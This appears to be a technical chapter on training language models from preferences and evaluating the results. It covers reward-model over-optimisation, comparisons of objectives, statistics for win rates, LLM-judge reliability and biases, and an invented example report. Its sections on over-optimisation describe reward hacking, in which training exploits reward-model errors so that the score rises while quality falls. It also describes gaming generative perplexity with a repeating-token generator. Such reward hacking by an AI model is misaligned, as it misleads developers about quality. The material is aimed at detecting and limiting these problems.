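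Zhang and Ranganath found that, across all their win-rate objectives, the final training loss predicted win rate better than the form of the objective, the strength of the KL penalty or the source of the preferences did. In theory RLHF ranks above DPO and DPO above SFT, but SFT is the easiest to optimise and RLHF the hardest. They therefore recommend running RLHF with several random seeds. Their result also helps explain why online DPO could match GRPO in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, even though online DPO's loss corresponds less directly to win rate.

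### Over-optimisation

A reward model only estimates what people prefer. As training raises the estimate, people usually like the model's responses more at first, but may then like them less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The table adapts an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model writes three responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's scores, which are invented, are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. It ranks the two common responses correctly but greatly overrates the rare one. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

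| β | Share of the overrated response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at β = 0.2. At first the model mostly shifts from the mediocre common response to the good one, and later it shifts to the overrated one.

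Quality falls as reward rises only if the reward model's errors grow among the responses that training favours. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Independent random noise also does limited harm. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with equal variance, quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of reward.

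### The measured curves

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured the decline with human judges. They trained summarisation models against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

Human labels were too expensive for a detailed study, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

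best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for 8 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced the decline after it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did barely better than chance. Strengthening the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further in KL from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry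 over to the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation curves for DPO-type losses, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Training offline therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for length didn't prevent it either.

The newest of these studies relates the amount of preference data to how far a model can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a best possible gain that grows roughly as

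√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond the point where K matches log M, apart from a constant, further optimisation mostly exploits errors. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify a limit only about 2.3 nats higher.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew slowly with data, even after they added noise that changed a third of the labels. The exact shape of that growth is less certain, because log M often fitted about as well as the square root of log M. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a model on the rewards, and no people judged the results.

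Experiments with simulated labels may also differ from practice. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, but its labels did not reproduce the over-optimisation they saw with human labels. To reproduce it, they had to imitate 13 different annotators and flip a quarter of the labels at random.

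### Signs and remedies

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) stresses that responses may not be improving even if the reward is rising and the KL divergence is within its limit. Developers therefore need judgements that aren't used in training. Every few hundred steps, they can have people compare a sample of the current model's responses with those of an earlier checkpoint. If the reward keeps rising while the win rate stalls, training has gone far enough.

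*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, also recommends checking the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons and reading the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. The held-out comparisons should include responses from the current model, because accuracy on the original comparisons is weak evidence of accuracy on text the reward model wasn't trained on.

Increasingly long responses are another sign. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the better version higher 63 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer during their chat runs and chose checkpoints using a reward corrected for length. Tests of other abilities matter too, since the chat reward would not have revealed the drop in mathematics.

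The simplest remedy is to stop training at the checkpoint people like best. A larger reward model and more labels allow training to go further. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 percentage points of reward-model accuracy from doubling the labels and 1.8 from doubling the model's size. New human labels on the current model's responses correct the reward-model errors it has begun to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeating this slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. Aouad and colleagues cite work that reduces over-optimisation by combining several reward models or lowering the score where the reward model is uncertain.

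### Whether matters of taste justify rollouts

The argument for training on fresh responses is weaker for taste than for mathematics. A program that checks the final answer to a math problem is nearly as reliable on new responses as on old ones, so generating more responses usually adds reliable information. A reward model for taste is most reliable on text like its training data, and training on fresh responses moves the language model's output away from that text.

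Even so, the LLM judges in the chat experiment preferred the responses of the model trained online by a wide margin. Online training can also use prompts that have no labels, and its rejected responses show the current model's faults instead of an older model's.

There is much less evidence from human judgements. In tests by Dubois and colleagues with LLaMA 7B, PPO raised the human win rate against DaVinci003 from 44 per cent after SFT to 55 per cent, more than any other training method they compared. When Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO directly, people preferred offline DPO's summaries. Both results are from 2023 and used weak models. Neither shows whether people would prefer online DPO to offline DPO on the same prompts, which is the choice a developer faces.

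For a small model, compute is a small part of the cost of training on fresh responses. By the operation counts above, online DPO takes three times the compute of offline DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 60,000 prompts and 400-token responses, online DPO would take about six GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Even if slow generation made the run ten times longer, it would cost under $200 at $3 per GPU-hour, far less than a contract for human labels. A good reward model, engineers to keep training stable, and repeated human checks all cost more than the compute.

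A developer can test whether fresh responses are likely to help before building an online system. After offline DPO, the developer samples several responses per prompt from the trained model and has people label a few hundred pairs. If the reward model agrees with these labels about as often as it did with labels on the original pairs, a second round of DPO on fresh pairs is worth trying. If agreement has fallen towards 50 per cent, which is chance level, training on more rollouts would mostly teach the model to exploit the reward model's errors, and the money is better spent on new labels.

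## Comparing two objectives fairly

A developer can check whether a reward model still works with a few hundred labels, but needs more to learn whether one objective trains a better model than another. Several comparisons in earlier sections were lopsided. The rival methods got little tuning in the tests of EMO and EBFT, and CPO used far more compute than its baseline.

### The procedure

1. Start both objectives from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and data. If the rival learns from preference pairs, train the cross-entropy model on the preferred responses, so that both models benefit from the labels.
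2. Keep some prompts for tuning and others for a single final test. Write down the main measure and the number of comparisons before looking at any results.
3. Tune the learning rate and stopping point as carefully for cross-entropy as for its rival. Choose checkpoints by judging responses, because validation loss can favour the wrong one. Tune the sampling settings for each model too, or a loss that merely sharpens the distribution may appear to improve the model.
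4. Match total compute, counting rollouts, scoring and tuning runs. By the earlier operation counts, SFT can have eight tuning runs for every three of DPO's. These are often more useful than extra epochs on a small dataset. If the totals can't match, report both, along with the price of any labels.
5. Train several models with each objective, changing the random seed that determines the order of the data and other chance events.
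6. Have people compare the two models' responses directly, without knowing which model wrote which, and put the responses in random order.
7. Report the wins, losses and ties, and the average length of each model's responses.

Adding more raters doesn't reduce the error that comes from training with too few random seeds. Suppose a model's win rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds. If each objective is trained once, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 2.8 points from the seeds alone. With five runs of each objective, that falls to 1.3 points.

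Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, has a good format for step 6. Visitors see two answers labelled A and B, vote for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and learn the models' names only afterwards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of these votes, reports that people's standards have risen. A developer should therefore collect judgements of both models over the same period, instead of comparing new ratings with last year's.

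Direct comparison also needs fewer judgements. In the human test of KTO, raters compared the KTO and DPO responses separately with a third set of responses. If all three sets are about equally good, detecting a given difference between KTO and DPO this way takes about four times as many judgements as comparing them directly.

### How many comparisons to collect

With n independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 0.5/√n. A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent. For a real difference to pass that mark 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power), the true win rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. If d is the true distance from 50 per cent, then

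n = (2.8 × 0.5 / d)² = (1.4 / d)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number.

Ties further raise the number of comparisons needed. In a test of question-answering assistants in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people rated 39 of 96 comparisons as ties. At that rate, getting 784 comparisons with a preference would take about 1,320 comparisons. Discarding the ties without reporting them would also make a small difference look larger. If 40 per cent of comparisons are ties and the new model wins 55 per cent of the rest, its win rate is 53 per cent when each tie counts as half a win.

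The formula is correct only if every comparison is independent. If three people judge the same two responses and one response is clearly better, they will mostly agree, so the second and third judgements add less information than judgements on new prompts would. The required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With three judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so 784 becomes about 1,250.

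The same formula applies to raters. Someone who dislikes long answers will judge every pair with that bias, and random order doesn't remove it. With 50 judgements per rater and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98 and the total is about 1,550 judgements. You therefore get the most information for the money by using many prompts with one judgement each, spread over many raters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply this kind of statistics to tests of language models.

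### An automatic score that nonsense can beat

Automatic scores need no human raters, but some reward the wrong thing. One example is generative perplexity. Researchers compute it by sampling text from the model being tested and measuring that text's perplexity under a separate, fixed model. They use it mainly for diffusion language models, which revise many tokens in parallel and whose cross-entropy usually can't be computed exactly.

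*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows why generative perplexity is unreliable. Its logarithm, multiplied by the text's length, is the entropy of the model's output plus the KL divergence from that output to the scoring model. The score can therefore improve because the text becomes more realistic or because it becomes less varied. As with reverse cross-entropy, a generator gets the best score by always writing the text that is most probable under the scoring model.

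Franca and Tong built four text generators that need no training. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, then repeats the list until the text is long enough. Measured with GPT-2 large, its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model, and 17.1 for real web text.

Researchers often guard against repetition by also reporting the entropy of the tokens within each text. Periodic-400 passed this check with an entropy of 5.93, compared with 5.48 for real text, because its list contains 400 different tokens. Entropy is computed separately for each text, so it doesn't detect that every text is identical. MAUVE, which compares whole collections, gave all four generators 0.01 or less. But MAUVE scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes. Every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024,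 and some changed rank.

Ranking the 12 trained models by generative perplexity gave nearly the same order as a large LLM judge's quality ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A score that works for ordinary models can still fail when a method exploits it. Some of EMO's large gain on a similar measure could therefore reflect less varied text rather than better quality.

### Two judges, one group of raters

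Franca and Tong also tested four LLM judges on the same models. The judges compared each pair of texts in both orders and could pick a winner, rate both as good or rate both as bad. Nine people compared 35-word openings, and the researchers kept 300 of their judgements, covering the 12 trained models and real text.

The ranking by Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. The ranking by MiniMax-M3 had almost no correlation with it. MiniMax-M3 rated 93 per cent of comparisons as ties, usually by labelling both texts bad. Nemotron rated 22 per cent as ties. MiniMax-M3's other judgements were too few to separate the models, and it ranked a generator of random common words third out of 21 sources.

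The figure of 0.67 is imprecise, because with 12 models a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9. People also read only the openings, while the judges read texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and people rated two of the models above real text. The contrast between the judges is still useful, because a developer can check a judge's tie rate before collecting any human labels.

### Agreement on chat responses

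Published figures for how often LLM judges agree with people vary widely, partly because researchers treat ties differently. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which two people agreed 63 per cent of the time when a tie counted as a separate verdict, and 81 per cent when ties were excluded.

Agreement with a majority of raters isn't directly comparable to agreement between individual raters, because a majority is less noisy than one person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56 per cent of the time, while an LLM matched the majority 72 per cent of the time. These figures don't show that the LLM is better than a person, because a single rater might also match the majority of the others more than 56 per cent of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) also compares a judge with the human majority,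 which the judge matched on 81.3 per cent of 400 pairs of replies to people receiving care.

Agreement is higher on narrow questions than on "Which response is better?", which leaves far more room for disagreement. When raters in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decided whether a response broke a specific rule, the judge's decisions matched theirs 86.7 per cent of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time.

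The evidence from Chatbot Arena is less favourable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared judges with individual votes on 4,676 matches. Among matches with a winner, a single judge that rated each response on a scale agreed with the vote 67.0 per cent of the time. Averaging ratings over three judges and five wordings of the instructions raised agreement to 72.5 per cent.

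Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, tested ten judge configurations on 100 English prompts for each of 20 recent models. They measured agreement between the judges and the original voters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.08 to 0.17. If each side wins half the time and there are no ties, a kappa of 0.17 means that the judge and the voter agree in only about 58 per cent of cases. The researchers also judged 200 prompts in English and French themselves and reached a kappa of 0.2 with the original votes. None of the LLM judges in their results reaches this figure, although they describe the judges as outperforming it.

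Differences in model strength probably explain much of the gap between these two studies. The matches with 67 per cent agreement came from an older collection that includes weaker models, while Lushtaku and colleagues used a newer collection of only strong models. Two objectives applied to the same base model usually produce similar responses, so agreement is likely to be closer to the lower figures.

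Judges rank whole models better than they predict single votes, but not well enough to detect small differences between models. In the same study, the best judge's Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength from chess) differed from the human ratings by 54 points on average. When two models are 54 points apart, the higher-rated one wins about 58 per cent of the time, which is a larger difference than most comparisons of objectives are meant to detect.

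### Random errors and biased ones

Suppose people prefer the new model's response to 55 per cent of prompts, and a judge reverses their verdict at random in a third of cases. The judge's win rate is then 51.7 per cent, and detecting the preference takes about 7,000 comparisons instead of 784. At the prices Lushtaku and colleagues list, 7,000 judgements cost between $2 and $30, so the extra comparisons are affordable. This calculation may overstate the number needed, since some of the disagreement between judges and people comes from noise in the human votes.

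A biased judge is a bigger problem because more data doesn't remove the bias. Suppose people prefer a new model in 100 of 200 comparisons and the old model in the other 100. A judge that makes 20 errors in each direction correctly reports a 50 per cent win rate for the new model. A judge that makes 40 errors, all in the new model's favour, reports 70 per cent. Both judges agree with people 80 per cent of the time.

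The usual confidence interval does not account for such a bias, because it reflects only the choice of prompts, not the choice of judge or instructions. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around the biased value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found this on the Arena matches, where ordinary intervals contained the correct value less often as the sample grew.

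### Position, shared style and length

Some judges favour whichever response comes first. Randomizing the order stops this bias from helping one model over the other, but it leaves noise. Asking the judge again with the responses swapped removes most of that noise. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer can count the comparison as a tie.

LLM judges also score their own text higher, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links this bias to how familiar the text is to the judge. The bias can skew the comparison when one objective moves a model toward the judge's style, for example because the same LLM labelled the training pairs. Using a judge from another developer that played no part in the training reduces this risk.

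Using a panel of LLM judges instead of one may help, but it doesn't always. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges followed human ratings better than one large judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), however, GPT-5-Thinking alone agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for a majority vote of three LLMs.

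Length is the bias with the best-known correction. AlpacaEval compares a model's responses with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and uses another copy of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both sets of responses had the same length. They fit a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

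The model term measures the general difference in quality, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the baseline. The length term is φ · tanh(difference in length / its standard deviation), where φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. Because tanh levels off, very long responses gain little extra. After fitting, the program sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate.

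For example, suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, and one model's responses are longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the longer responses win 65 per cent of the judge's comparisons. Without the length term, the win rate is 50 per cent.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking the baseline model for brief or detailed answers. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

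The correction can also remove a difference that people care about. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared three kinds of GPT-4 responses with AlpacaEval's reference responses:

| GPT-4 responses | Human win rate | Judge's win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

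In all three cases the uncorrected figure was closer to the human one. A longer response often contains more of what the reader wants, and the correction can't separate useful detail from padding. When the researchers compared each response with a reference of similar length instead, people and the judge differed by only about one point. A developer should report both win rates with the average lengths and let people decide whether the extra text is worth reading.

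### Checking a judge against people

A developer can best check a judge on a few hundred pairs from the comparison itself, with several people judging each pair. The developer can then measure how often the judge agrees with a person and how often two people agree with each other, with and without ties. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a similar standard for 54 judges. Its human raters had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and judges counted as human-like if their kappa was close to that. Larger models didn't always do better. Llama 3.1 had a kappa of 0.798 with 70 billion parameters and 0.790 with 405 billion.

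Kappa should be reported alongside plain agreement because a judge can agree often just by choosing the usual winner. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts at nearly the same rate (75.3 and 73.9 per cent), but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

The developer should also count the judge's errors separately for each model, which would reveal the problem with the judge that gave the 70 per cent figure in the example above. Repeating the same judgement is not a substitute for this check. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human raters' scores. Noise in human ratings does not always explain the disagreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their scores had an average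 correlation of 0.97.

A model judge's agreement with people needs to be checked on each task. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, found that GPT-4 matched people's ordering of pairs of English responses with an accuracy of 0.81 when it had reference answers and 0.62 when it didn't. On tasks with long answers, the accuracy was 0.58 with reference answers and 0.50 without. GPT-4 is now an old model, but giving a judge correct answers where they exist is still a sensible precaution.

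After the check, the developer should keep the judge's version, instructions and settings fixed. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that someone could otherwise adjust the judge until a favoured method wins. They also note that companies update or retire closed models, which makes old results impossible to repeat.

### Prompts outside the training data, and variety

A test that uses only prompts like those in training can give a misleading ranking. In the study that tested KTO on unfamiliar prompts, Karouzos and colleagues also trained the same Llama and OLMo models with SFT, DPO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. Between training and testing, they switched from Reddit posts to news, from cybercrime to violence, and from engineering questions to cooking questions. GPT-5-nano compared the models' summaries and answers with reference responses.

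The table gives some of the summarisation results for Llama. To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and turned each summary into a vector that represents its meaning. The variety score is 1 minus the average similarity between vectors for the same prompt, so a higher score means more varied summaries.

| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news | Variety on news |
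|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | 0.21 |
| SFT on synthetic news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| SFT and DPO on synthetic news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07 |

DPO led GRPO by 27 points on Reddit posts, but the two were about equal on news. A developer who tested only on Reddit posts would have concluded that DPO was much better, even if most users wanted news summaries.

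The last two models were trained on news summaries written by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had the highest win rates, and their summaries were by far the least varied. About 10 per cent of the summaries from models trained this way followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 per cent of human summaries. The judge saw one summary at a time, so it could not detect the repetition. Such a template may do little harm in news summaries, but it would harm creative writing.

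The DPO model trained on engineering questions also used needless engineering jargon when answering cooking questions, which the judge did not fully penalise by default. The model's win rate on cooking questions was 61.5 per cent, but it fell to 57.6 per cent when the researchers told the judge to penalise such jargon.

These results come from one group of training settings, with one score per combination and no repeated seeds, so differences of a few points mean little. Noise is unlikely to explain why DPO led by 27 points on Reddit posts but had no such lead on news, though PPO's low score on Reddit posts may reflect poor settings. After training on Reddit, PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than DPO's, even though Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online training preserves variety.

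### An example report

In this invented example, a software company wants to know whether DPO would improve its support assistant more than SFT on the same preferred responses would.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The same 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on support conversations |
| Training data | 20,000 preference pairs with responses of about 400 tokens; SFT uses only the preferred ones |
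| Tuning | 40 settings for SFT and 12 for DPO, with a checkpoint after each of three epochs; top-p tuned for each model |
| Training compute | About 36 GPU-hours for SFT and 37 for DPO, including tuning and final runs |
| Labels and scoring | The same 20,000 human labels for both; LLM judging during tuning cost $24 for SFT and $7 for DPO |
| Seeds | Five final runs of each objective, compared in five pairs |
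| Human judgements | 50 raters, with ten for each pair of runs; blind, in random order, one judgement per prompt |
| Support questions | 1,500 comparisons: DPO better in 660, SFT better in 510, 330 ties |
| DPO win rate on support questions | 55.0%, counting ties as half; 52, 54, 55, 56 and 58% in the five pairs; 95% interval 52.2 to 57.8% |
| Other prompts | 1,000 comparisons: DPO better in 340, SFT better in 380, 280 ties; DPO win rate 48.0%, interval 44.6 to 51.4% |
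| Average length on support questions | 210 tokens for SFT and 265 for DPO |
| Pairs of similar length | 310 support comparisons with lengths within 10%; DPO win rate 51%, interval 46 to 56% |
| Variety | 0.31 for SFT and 0.22 for DPO, from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts |
| LLM judge on support questions | DPO win rate 58%, with both orders judged; 70% agreement with people where both chose a winner |
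| Judge's errors | It chose DPO in 38% of cases where people chose SFT, and SFT in 24% of cases where people chose DPO |
| Conclusion | People preferred DPO's answers to support questions, but the test found no gain on other prompts. The LLM judge exaggerated the gain, and longer answers may account for much of it. The company will balance the training pairs by length and repeat the comparison before it switches to DPO. |
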